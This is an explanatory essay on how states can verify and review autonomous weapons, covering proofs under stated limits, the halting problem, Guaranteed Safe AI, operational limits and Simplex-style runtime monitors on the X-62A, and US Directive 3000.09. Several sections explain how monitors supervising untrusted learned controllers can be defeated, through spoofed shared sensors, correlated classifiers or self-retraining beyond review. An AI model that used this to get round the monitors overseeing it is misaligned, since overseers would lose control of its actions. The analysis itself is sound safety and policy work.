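A processor is one of the easiest physical objects to model. People designed it to follow a written description, each copy is meant to be the same, and a slightly low voltage still registers as the intended value, so small disturbances disappear. Rain on a lens doesn't follow a written description. Barwise thought the models of computers were better than most in applied mathematics, and that the serious difficulty was modelling users and surroundings. Compared with that, he wrote, "modeling the computer, or the solar system, is a piece of cake".

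Engineers can sometimes use limits instead of an exact model. Suppose a munition lands within 30 metres of the point its software calculates. This figure is the sum of three limits: the error in its position is at most 10 metres, the steering error is at most 8 metres, and wind of up to 20 metres per second can push it at most 12 metres off course. A proof that uses these limits covers every pattern of gusts up to 20 metres per second, so nobody has to predict the wind. Weather records show how often the wind exceeds that speed.

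A proof that assumes a limit on a munition's position error works badly against an enemy. An enemy might broadcast false satellite signals that shift the munition's calculated position by two kilometres. Engineers could raise the limit to cover that, but the munition would then have to aim at points at least two kilometres inside its permitted area. If the area is three kilometres across, there are no such points, and the munition would be provably safe only because it could never strike. The alternative is to leave false signals out of the model, which gives an enemy who knows or guesses this a reason to use them.

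Camera images are harder to cover in a proof than wind, even without enemy interference. A single number provides most of the information about wind that a proof requires. The image of a vehicle depends on its paint, its load, the mud on it, the light, the background and the viewing angle, and no simple limits on these factors separate tanks from tractors. To prove that the classifier correctly identifies tanks under camouflage nets, engineers would need a mathematical description of every image such a tank could produce.

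### Rice's theorem and the halting problem

The argument from logic would apply even if engineers had a perfect model. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose such a program, H, existed. Someone could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if H outputs yes and stops if H outputs no. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist.

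Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to properties of what a program does, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single method can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. "Never orders a strike outside the permitted area" is a property of this kind.

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014), in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, use the halting problem to argue that autonomous weapons cannot always act morally. They work through variations on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit people unless somebody intervenes. In the early variations, either no choice is good or nobody could know which one is. For example, you could shoot a saboteur who is pulling a railway switch, but you do not know that the switch has rusted and will not move.

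In the last variation, all the facts are available. A suspected saboteur hands over the code she wrote to control the switch. A robot must detain her if the software can ever send a train towards people working on the track, and otherwise must release her. Englert and colleagues prove that no robot can decide correctly for every program, even if all the programs are certain to finish quickly.

The proof turns any instance of the halting problem into a problem about a switch. For any program B and input y, one can write switch software that, when it receives a signal of length n, runs B on y for n steps and sends the train towards the workers if B stops within those steps. This software always finishes, in a time roughly proportional to n. But a signal that endangers the workers exists if and only if B eventually stops on y. A robot that could judge all such software correctly could therefore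 solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

In their military version, a drone lands on convoys of self-driving vehicles, reads the autopilot code and must use deadly force only if the code is malicious. They also worry that a government might cite the theorem to excuse a war crime as mathematically unavoidable.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but not a proof about one particular program, so it would be a poor excuse for not attempting one. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), makes this point against a similar argument about superintelligent AI. Its example is a program whose behaviour anyone can work out, because it only prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes.

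The munition's developers can choose to write a program simple enough to verify. In any given system of logic, some safe programs have no proof of safety, but a reviewer can reject those along with the dangerous ones. The robot in the thought experiment can't do this, because detaining an innocent engineer counts as a wrong answer. A state that rejects a safe munition may lose money or a military advantage, but it does not break the law.

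The theorem also depends on signals of unlimited length. A real munition has fixed memory and a limited flight time, so it has finitely many states, and a tool could in principle check them all. In practice there may be far too many to check, since even one kilobyte of memory can be in 2^8192, or about 10^2466, states. The tank classifier performs a fixed series of calculations on an image of fixed size, so undecidability is no obstacle to verifying it.

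Englert and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may be rare or artificial. They would prefer that nobody develop autonomous weapons, but they recommend that regulators require makers of intelligent machines to supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. Their theorem is consistent with that recommendation, so it gives little support to premise 7.

### Guaranteed safe AI

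The most ambitious case for proofs about the physical world comes from Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The 17 researchers, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, write about AI in general and not about weapons. They want developers of safety-critical AI to supply three things:

- **A world model**, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
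- **A safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier**, which proves that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the world model covers the weather, the time of day, the car's other components and the behaviour of other road users. The model can give a set of things each person might do, rather than predict what they will do, and the proof can be required to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that fewer than 0.4 percent per decade collapsed once engineers understood the theory better.

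The best reply from proponents of formal verification to the objection that the world is too complex is that every method of ensuring safety relies on assumptions about the world, and the world model in a proof makes those assumptions explicit. The engineers who tested the M85 bomblet on flat gravel also made an assumption about the conditions of war, and a reviewer might have questioned it if they had had to write it down.

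The approach can also account for uncertainty about the model. If the chance that the model is wrong in any one step is at most ε, a system that is safe in the model will be safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose the munition takes one step per second and ε is 1 in 10,000. The guaranteed probability of safety is about 94 percent for a ten-minute flight, but only about 12 percent for a six-hour one. The true probability could be much higher, because an error in the model does not necessarily lead to an unlawful strike.

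To guarantee 99 percent over six hours, ε, the chance per second of a mismatch between model and reality, would have to be below about 1 in 2.1 million. By the zero-failure rule, engineers would need about 75 days of flight without a mismatch to show this, even if every second counted as an independent trial. The flights would also have to take place in the conditions of the coming war.

Critics doubt that anyone can supply a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, gives the example of the lander that carried the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in its software, but they had no proof that it would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis he cites attributes about a fifth of the risk to software, so flawless software would leave the other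 four-fifths. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, complains that the approach has not solved the problem but "just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the exact temperature. The paper also cites a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that represented the bat's soft rubber as three imaginary springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, though nobody had certified a limit on the simulation's error. This is better evidence that simple models are useful than that they can support guarantees, since a robot can miss many balls and still win.

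A proof is worthwhile if checking its assumptions about the world is easier than testing the weapon directly. For example, it is easier to find out whether the wind will exceed 20 metres per second than to test the munition in every pattern of gusts. But to guarantee that the munition never strikes a crew who have surrendered, engineers would need a world model that includes all the ways people surrender and how each looks to the sensor. Building that model would be at least as hard as testing the munition against every form of surrender.

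Another of the programme's arguments does not apply to weapons. Dalrymple and colleagues reason that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, its world must be predictable enough to model. But a munition can kill a farmer by mistake without planning or predicting anything, so its ability to do harm does not show that its surroundings can be modelled.

Verifiers have improved a lot since 2024. Dalrymple and colleagues suggested that AI could do much of the proof writing, and by July 2026 Kan and colleagues had a system that proved every theorem they gave it. World models are harder to improve this way, because a proof checker can reject a bad proof within minutes, but no comparable tool can check a description of a future war.

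The taxiway problems in the 2026 verifier competition already use a small learned world model, a network that generates the camera's view. Only tests can show whether a real camera on a wet taxiway would produce different images from the network's.

### What "verified in all circumstances" can mean

A supplier who calls a munition "verified in all circumstances" can truthfully mean that a particular version of its software meets a stated specification for every input that a stated model allows. If the specification concerns the permitted area, the full claim might be: "This version of the flight software, on the munition's processor, never begins a dive that ends outside the area, provided that the hardware works as described, the position error is at most 10 metres, the steering error is at most 8 metres and the wind is at most 20 metres per second."

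A reviewer can examine each condition separately. Range trials can measure the steering error, and weather records show how often the wind is too strong. For the position error, the reviewer needs someone who knows what the enemy's jammers and false signals can do.

Nobody can yet write a comparable sentence for "never strikes a tractor". The proof would have to assume that the classifier recognises every tractor, which is most of what the reviewer wanted to establish.

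## Limits on use and monitors during operation

The compliance claim covers every circumstance in a stated set C, so a smaller set makes the claim easier to support. A state can shrink C by restricting when and where commanders may use the weapon. For example, nobody can yet prove that the vehicle-hunting munition never strikes a tractor, but a state can forbid its forces to use the munition where there are tractors. Engineers can also add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks a system in operation and blocks or overrides actions outside set limits.

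Rules and monitors both define the weapon's operating conditions, the stated range of places, times, targets and environments in which forces may use it. Engineers call this range the operational design domain. The state then has to support the claims that the weapon behaves lawfully within these conditions and that it stays within them.

### How limits remove circumstances

Suppose again that 20 factors with five levels each affect the munition. If the state allows strikes only by day, in dry weather and over open ground, and also fixes the altitude, viewing angle and maximum wind, six factors stay at one level each. The number of combinations falls by a factor of 5^6, or 15,625, to about six billion. If the state ran a million simulations at a time and each took one second, it could test them all in less than two hours instead of three years. Keeping the munition away from farms also removes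 situations that nobody would have thought to simulate.

In October 2025 the ICRC called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot understand, predict and explain. It proposes a combination of limits for all other autonomous weapons, and kept those limits in a later edition of its paper.

| Proposed limit | What it mostly removes | What it leaves |
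|---|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature | Lorries and buildings whose status depends on their use | Surrendering crews, civilian vehicles that look like tanks |
| A small area | People and objects elsewhere | Anything that enters the area |
| A short duration | Slow changes, such as families returning home | Fast changes, such as a surrender |
| Few strikes | Long runs of the same mistake | The first mistakes |
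| No civilians or civilian objects present | Nearly all direct civilian harm | Wrong information about who is there |
| A person who can supervise and intervene | Mistakes the person notices in time | Mistakes that happen too fast, or while the enemy is jamming the radio |

Limits on area and duration reinforce each other. Suppose a commander launches the munition when no civilian vehicles are present, and they then arrive at an average rate of one per hour for every 50 square kilometres. An average of 12 would enter an area of 100 square kilometres during a six-hour mission, compared with 0.1 for an area of ten square kilometres over half an hour. If the munition misidentifies one civilian vehicle in 50 as a tank, the tighter limits reduce the expected number of mistaken strikes from 0.24 to 0.002 with the same classifier.

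A limit on the number of strikes caps the damage from a fault that every copy of the software shares, though it doesn't make any one strike more likely to be lawful. If a commander launches five munitions instead of 500, and each can strike once, a fault that makes them all attack the same type of lorry can destroy at most five lorries.

Armed forces already use many of these limits. According to the ICRC, they use most autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, many of the weapons are fixed in place, and an operator supervises almost all of them. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) describes how forces use radar and radio to keep civilian aircraft and ships away from air-defence systems. Active protection systems, which shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle, work without human intervention, but the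 crew can switch them off if the surroundings make them dangerous. Armed sentry posts find targets automatically, but a person decides whether to fire.

Some limits on use depend on keeping people away from the weapon, as with landmines. Armies fenced off minefields and put up warning signs, but Boulanin and colleagues conclude that these measures did not effectively reduce the risk to civilians, and most states banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The ICRC therefore says that weapons nobody can supervise should destroy or neutralise themselves, with a backup that deactivates them if the first mechanism fails.

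### Sha's Simplex design

A monitor could stop a munition from flying over a boundary, which a written rule alone does not do. The best-known design for such a monitor is Simplex, developed by the computer scientist Lui Sha. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) introduces the idea with a program that sorts a list.

Suppose engineers have a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items, but a small verified component prevents it from adding, deleting or changing any. When it finishes, a check goes through the list once to confirm that the items are in order. If they are not, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the answer is always correct whatever the fast program does.

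Checking a moving vehicle is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single steering command is correct. Simplex instead checks whether the vehicle could still recover after carrying it out:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the vehicle would be in after carrying out the command.
3. If the fallback controller could still keep the vehicle within its limits from that state, the monitor lets the command through.
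4. Otherwise, the monitor rejects the command and switches to the fallback.

The monitor has to act before the vehicle reaches a limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit the wall yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

The munition's fallback could be to turn away from the edge of its permitted area. If it flies at 20 metres per second and banks at 45 degrees, its turning radius is v²/(g tan 45°), or about 41 metres. Suppose it travels 20 metres in the second it takes to bank and 10 metres in the half second between the monitor's position checks, and that the measured position may be wrong by 10 metres. The monitor must then switch to the fallback while the munition is at least 81 metres from the edge.

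Engineers can prove that, under this arrangement, a munition that starts at a safe distance from the edge stays inside the area whatever commands the complex controller sends. The proof assumes nothing about the complex controller, which could be a neural network or a person. According to Sha, engineers do have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the monitor or the fallback, that the fallback runs in time, and that it works correctly despite all the faults they have assumed. The kind of isolation seL4 provides could help with the first of these.

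The theorem still depends on a model of flight. If the model leaves out wind, a tailwind of ten metres per second could carry the munition about 50 metres further than predicted and out of the area.

A monitor also makes updates easier. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to verify the monitor again when they change the complex controller. After retraining the tank classifier, for instance, engineers could keep the proof about the boundary but would have to repeat the tests of how well the munition recognises tanks.

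The Boeing 777 uses a version of this design. Its normal flight controller is complex, and its backup uses control laws from the 747, which by then had been in use for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft in conditions that the backup could handle. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) describes a later variant that relies on checks during operation instead of requiring the backup to be verified in advance.

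### From fighter jets to learned pilots

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A monitor called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues use this case to show that the same design works whether the unreliable controller is a program or a person.

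Aviation now has a standard for such monitors. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) offers them as an alternative to assuring a complex function at the design stage. An earlier version, which Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues discuss, was for unmanned aircraft. According to AI Standards Hub's entry on the standard, the monitoring components must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets. The standard covers flight safety and does not cover the choice of targets.

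The US Air Force has flown learned controllers with this kind of protection on the X-62A, a modified F-16. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the safety trips disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and hand control to a safety pilot. The system dates from the 1990s, and engineers left it unchanged when they installed machine-learning controllers in 2022. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, called these controllers "completely unproven robots", but said every test had been no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

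Edwards Air Force Base reports that the X-62A team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In 2023 the aircraft flew mock dogfights against a piloted F-16, coming within 2,000 feet of it. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during these dogfights. This is weak evidence of how often the AI would need a safety pilot. Even 21 independent flights without an intervention would only show, with 95 percent confidence, that the intervention rate is below about 13 percent, and the software kept changing. The more important result is that engineers could change the software so often while relying on the same protection.

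In September 2024 a newer monitor, Guardrails, flew on the X-62A. Instead of switching abruptly, it mixes the pilot's command with a fallback command, in this form:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback command

The weight λ is close to 0 far from a limit and rises to 1 at the limit. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove that in their model this weighting keeps the aircraft where the fallback, a level 180-degree turn, can always return it to safety. They then ran 14 tests in which a human pilot tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft above its altitude floor, below its ceiling and on the correct side of a virtual fence.

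The aircraft exceeded the 4 g acceleration limit by fractions of a g, because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumed. Singletary and colleagues say that a larger margin or a better model would correct this. The measured overshoot was harmless, but it shows that a proof that holds for a model can fail slightly for the aircraft.

These flights did not test Guardrails with a learned controller. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tests a related monitor on a simulated X-62A flown by a neural network. In more recent flights, the real aircraft carried out 27 autonomous intercepts using live infrared data, according to DefenseScoop. The limits in the monitor tests were on altitude, acceleration and position, which instruments can measure. None required the monitor to determine whether an object was a lawful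 target.

### A ship's gun in a declared zone

A ship's defence gun is a favourable case for combining limits by rule and by machine. Suppose a navy tells all aircraft and shipping to keep ten kilometres away from one of its ships. The monitor allows the gun to fire automatically at an object x only if:

distance(x) ≤ 4 km and speed(x) ≥ 300 m/s and miss(x) ≤ 200 m

Here miss(x) is the distance at which x would pass the ship if x kept its present course. Engineers can prove that the gun's software never fires automatically unless the measured values meet all three conditions. If the radar's speed error is at most 15 metres per second, the gun cannot fire at anything whose true speed is below 285 metres per second.

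This excludes boats, helicopters, light aircraft and airliners coming in to land. An airliner cruising ten kilometres overhead is too slow and too far away. A slow enemy drone is excluded too, so the crew would need another way to stop it.

Several cases remain, and they need different kinds of evidence.

| Remaining case | Evidence a reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| A friendly fighter flies fast towards the ship | Trials of the radio identification system, including with faulty equipment, and records of how often pilots leave agreed routes |
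| A fast civil jet strays into the zone | Records of traffic and speeds nearby, and checks that warnings reach pilots |
| The radar reports a false speed or a false object | Trials in rain, in rough seas and against jamming |
| The radar confuses a slow aircraft with a missile near it | Staged flights with two objects close together |
| The clock or another component drifts | A test at least as long as the longest continuous use |
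| Shells that miss the target land on a boat | Measurements of where shells fall, and checks that the area is clear |

The friendly fighter is probably the hardest case. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has a broken identification transmitter and one in 100 flies straight at the ship fast enough to meet the rule. If these events were independent, both would happen on one flight in 100,000. But a fighter damaged in combat may well have a broken transmitter and fly straight back to its ship, so engineers cannot multiply the two rates without evidence about damaged aircraft.

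A supervisor might recognise the fighter, but an object four kilometres away at 300 metres per second reaches the ship in about 13 seconds.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in two incidents. The Patriot is a defensive system that attacks missiles and aircraft, and its crews supervised it, so it already operated under several of the limits that the ICRC recommends.

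Boulanin and colleagues attribute both incidents to the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person monitoring an automatic system can't understand a sudden emergency quickly enough to respond properly. John Hawley of the US Army Research Laboratory recalled that the commander in charge of the Patriots asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

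Having a person who can intervene is therefore not enough. Supervisors tend to stop checking a system that is usually right, and the rarer its mistakes, the less practice they get at spotting them. Yet even rare mistakes can make up a large share of alerts, as with tanks and civilian vehicles. Suppose a battery detects 20 missiles and 10,000 friendly aircraft, and misclassifies one friendly aircraft in 2,000 as a missile. It would give 25 alerts, five of them for friendly aircraft. A crew that approved every alert would be wrong one time in five, although the system classified 99.95 percent of friendly aircraft correctly.

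Too little trust can also be dangerous. Boulanin and colleagues cite Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, as an example of the accidents that happen when operators ignore or override correct information from an automatic system. A review that counts supervision as a safeguard should therefore measure how well crews supervise, by inserting false targets into long, uneventful exercises and recording how often the crews stop the system in time.

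### Limits that depend on sensors

A monitor can enforce a boundary because it can compare a position with a map, but it has no such measurement for surrender.

Engineers could add a second classifier as a monitor for the first, and block a strike if either reports a civilian vehicle. If each misses one tractor in 100 and their mistakes are independent, both will miss one in 10,000. But if they were trained on similar images, they may fail on the same tractors. If the second misses 30 percent of the tractors that the first misses, both will miss three in 1,000. That is still fewer than the first would miss alone, but 30 times as many as if their mistakes were independent.

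The monitor may also share a sensor with the system it checks. If both get their position from the same satellite receiver, an enemy who sends false signals can move the munition out of its area without triggering the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checks for failed components and implausible data, but acknowledge that a monitor adds parts that can fail and gives hackers more to attack. They advise against using a monitor if engineers can already verify a simpler controller or test it well enough.

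### When holding fire is dangerous

Simplex needs a fallback that is always safe. Not attacking is a fairly good fallback for the munition but not for the ship's gun, because sailors may die if the monitor wrongly blocks the gun from firing at a missile.

Holding fire is unlikely to break the law of war, even when defenders die as a result. A reviewer concerned only with unlawful strikes could therefore make the monitor very strict, but a navy would not accept a gun that often failed to fire. The Patriot battery at Dhahran did not fire at an incoming Scud in 1991, and other Patriot batteries fired at allied aircraft in 2003. Changing the threshold for firing usually makes one of these mistakes less common and the other more common, but better sensors or identification can reduce both.

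The developers of Auto GCAS faced a similar choice. They ranked its requirements as do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions, in that order. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary recovery manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. The system therefore waits until after an alert pilot would have acted, which leaves some risk that it will act too late. It also does not act if a component it relies on has failed, so pilots can lose its protection when they already have another fault to deal with.

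### Limits that change during a war

Commanders can also change limits. Auto GCAS has an off switch, and a second mode with smaller safety margins for low flying. Both features made the system more acceptable to pilots but reduce its protection. If slow drones began to attack the ship, its captain might lower the gun's speed threshold from 300 to 40 metres per second. The software would still apply the threshold, but helicopters and airliners coming in to land would now exceed it, and most of the evidence in the review would no longer apply.

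The ICRC sees a general trend of states widening both the types of target and the situations in which they use autonomous weapons. Engineers can make some changes harder by locking a weapon's limits so that a crew can't alter them alone. A lock could also prevent a change that would save lives, so the state would need a fast way to review and approve such changes.

Conditions can also move outside the limits without anyone changing a setting. The ICRC warns that changes after activation can invalidate a commander's legal assessment, and that such changes become more likely as the area and duration of use grow. Monitors can detect some of them, such as stronger wind or a longer running time. A limit on running time in the Patriot's software would have prompted the crew at Dhahran to restart their battery.

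The munition's sensors may not show that families have returned to a village or that farmers have started the harvest. Approval to use the munition could expire after an hour unless someone checks the area again. This would stop the commander from relying on last week's information, although conditions could still change within the hour.

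## How states decide without a guarantee

Besides approving or rejecting a weapon outright, reviewers can usually approve it only for some uses, ask for more tests, or approve the present version and require a new review before anyone changes it. These options let a state act on incomplete evidence, provided that somebody notices when the evidence no longer applies.

### Conditions and stages

Suppose the vehicle-hunting munition has ignored civilian vehicles in 2,995 trials in open country, engineers have proved that its software keeps it inside its permitted area, and nobody has tested it in snow or in a town. Reviewers could approve it for use against tanks for an hour at a time, by day, in open country that has no snow on the ground and that civilians have left. The state must then turn these conditions into software settings, orders and training, because a commander may never read the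 legal memo.

Reviewers' options depend on when they first see a weapon. At the design stage they have no test results, but engineers can still change an unlawful target profile cheaply. By the time the weapon is ready for delivery, reviewers have far more evidence, but rejecting it would waste years of work, so officials will press for approval. Reviewing in stages reduces this problem because lawyers can rule out unlawful designs early, tell engineers which test results the review will need, and make the final decision once those results are available.

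### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a written argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims and gives the evidence for each. Engineers have long used such arguments, called safety cases, for railways and nuclear plants. For the munition, the main claim might be that a commander who follows the conditions has good grounds to expect its strikes to be lawful.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
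|---|---|---|
| The munition strikes only inside the area | A proof about the flight software, trials of steering error | False satellite signals |
| No civilians are in the area | Surveillance during the last hour | People who are indoors, or who return |
| Whatever it strikes there is a tank | Trials with tanks and civilian vehicles | New camouflage or decoys |
| The tank's crew have not surrendered | Staged surrenders | Ways of surrendering that nobody staged |

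If reviewers think each of the four claims has a 2 percent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 8 percent, regardless of how the claims are related. If they think the claim about surrender has a 30 percent chance of being false, their confidence that all four are true cannot exceed 70 percent, even if they are certain of the other three. More trials with tractors would then add almost nothing, and the reviewers should ask for better evidence about surrender or for conditions that make surrender less likely.

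An assurance case can also be written as a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, and had looked for documents to support that conclusion. A ministry could reduce this risk by paying a separate team to look for flaws in the argument before anyone approves the weapon.

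Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its rules for military AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). The policy covers AI throughout the ministry, including in weapons, from planning to disposal. It supplements the Article 36 review.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has published more detailed rules for autonomous weapons in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 version calls for verification, validation and realistic testing that give "sufficient confidence" in three things:

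- The weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses practicable countermeasures.
- It completes its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends, and otherwise stops or asks the operator.
- It is robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

The directive defines "failure" to include jamming, decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" as well as broken parts and coding errors, so a contractor can't excuse a mistaken strike by saying that nobody foresaw the situation. But it defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. The United States thus openly accepts some residual risk, though the directive sets no numerical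 limit on it.

Testers must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts of a system work together, repeatedly test the system's defences against hackers, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data. The department keeps collecting data after the main operational trials. If engineers change the software, testers check that its critical safety features still work, look for new operating states (conditions the system can be in), and test the system's behaviour in each one. A change in how the system moves between states may require operational tests of the whole weapon. None of this requires a mathematical proof, because "verification" here means checking the system against its requirements.

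Those requirements are least definite for the AI, which is the hardest part of the munition to assess. The directive assigns an official to oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the elements without AI. For the AI, officials have to write testable requirements that apply the department's ethical principles, such as traceability and reliability. Testers also have to show that the AI is robust according to its design requirements, so the tank classifier could pass testing if its designers set those requirements too low.

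Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. Both groups include the department's head of policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Lawyers complete a preliminary review before the first approval and a final review before the second. The munition would need both approvals even if its operator chose the model of tank to attack, because the directive does not count a model as a specific group of operator-selected targets.

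A ship's defence gun would probably need neither. The directive exempts supervised systems that defend crewed vessels and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people. The exemption also seems to cover a Patriot battery guarding a base, although Patriots shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior approvals in cases of urgent military need. As the directive is worded, the waiver doesn't cover the separate sections that require testing and legal review, but it does remove the senior officials' check that both were adequate.

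### Fewer testers and a faster timetable

The directive relies heavily on the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the tests were realistic and rigorous enough. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, roughly half its previous size. The armed services run most of the tests, so the cut does not halve the amount of testing. But it shrinks the office meant to judge those tests independently of the services, which want the weapons.

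In June 2026 President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*), apparently through National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. *Trump Signs NSPM-11* (Tech Jacks Solutions 2026) reports that the memorandum gave the defence secretary about 90 days, until around 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The article describes an update as confirmed when 86 days still remained, but warns that this could be an earlier revision. If so, it is most likely the January 2023 rewrite. A newer text may therefore have replaced the 2023 requirements, and contractors would be wise to check whether they are still current.

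A revision could speed up approval without weakening the tests, for instance by letting officials work on several stages at once. Dropping the requirement for tests against an adaptive enemy would be a much greater change, because those tests address the main reason results from a test range fail to carry over to war.

### Weapons that change after review

A review applies to the version that the reviewers saw. Under the 2023 directive, a modified weapon needs new senior approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those that officials approved. A new tank classifier is clearly a substantial change and a correction to a display is not, but retraining the old classifier on 500 extra photographs is harder to judge. The number of photographs is a poor guide, since even a few can change how a network responds to images unlike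 any of them.

The directive also creates a tension between updating a weapon quickly and reviewing it fully. Before fielding, testers must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If the enemy starts hiding tanks under farmers' plastic sheeting, the army will want new software within days, but a full review might take months.

Engineers can shorten the work by comparing the old and new versions on stored images. As with a simulator and reality, the new failure rate is at most the old one plus the rate of disagreement. Suppose the old version mistakes at most 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for tanks, and the versions disagree on 400 of a million stored images of civilian vehicles. The new version then mistakes at most about 1.4 in 1,000, and experts can find out whether it is better or worse by checking only those 400 images. This works only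 if the stored images resemble what the munition will encounter. They are unlikely to include many trailers under plastic sheeting, the case that matters most for this update.

Frequent updates also give faulty versions more chances to pass. If engineers release a new version every week and test each one 2,995 times, they need almost 156,000 trials a year. Suppose five of the 52 versions have a fault that raises the failure rate to 1 in 1,000. Each of the five has a 5 percent chance of passing every trial, so the army has about a 23 percent chance of fielding at least one of them.

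Systems that keep learning after activation are even harder to review, because no engineer decides when a new version begins. In *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons*, McFarland and Assaad (2023) propose that each review must cover all behaviour the system could adopt before the next review. Let V be the set of versions the system could become in that period. The compliance claim then becomes that every version v in V acts lawfully in every circumstance c in C.

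Whether a state can meet this condition depends on how large V is. If the army freezes the software between reviews, V has one member, and an ordinary review is enough to meet the condition.

Reviewers can also handle a small, bounded adjustment. Suppose the munition strikes only when its classifier's confidence reaches a threshold, which it can raise from 95 percent to as high as 99 percent. Any image that triggers a strike at a threshold of 97 percent also triggers one at 95, so testing at 95 percent reveals every mistaken strike the munition would make on the test images at any higher setting. Results for a whole mission don't carry over as directly, because a munition that passes up a doubtful tank at a higher setting keeps flying and may come across a tractor and strike it by mistake.

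If the classifier can retrain itself in the field, V is far too large. For a network with seven million parameters, each stored in eight bits, the number of possible versions has more than 16 million digits. The learning process would reach only a tiny fraction of them, but which ones depends on the images the munition encounters, and the enemy can choose some of those images. Testers therefore can't sample versions in the proportions that war will produce.

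Even so, a state could meet the condition for some properties. The proof that a monitor keeps the munition inside its area does not depend on the controller that the monitor supervises, so it holds for every version in V, as long as learning can't alter the monitor. No comparable monitor exists for telling tanks from tractors, so for that task the condition amounts in practice to a ban on learning between reviews. Armies could still collect images in the field, retrain the classifier at home and review the result.

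### From national reviews to common rules

Goussac and Liivoja, who returned to the subject in July 2026, regard legal reviews of military AI as essential but insufficient. Reviews are essential because without them, nobody with legal authority has to ask what the test results mean before the weapon reaches a commander. They are insufficient because the state that wants the weapon also conducts the review, usually in secret, and two states can reach different decisions on identical evidence. A review also can't settle what states should do collectively, such as whether to ban a type of weapon.

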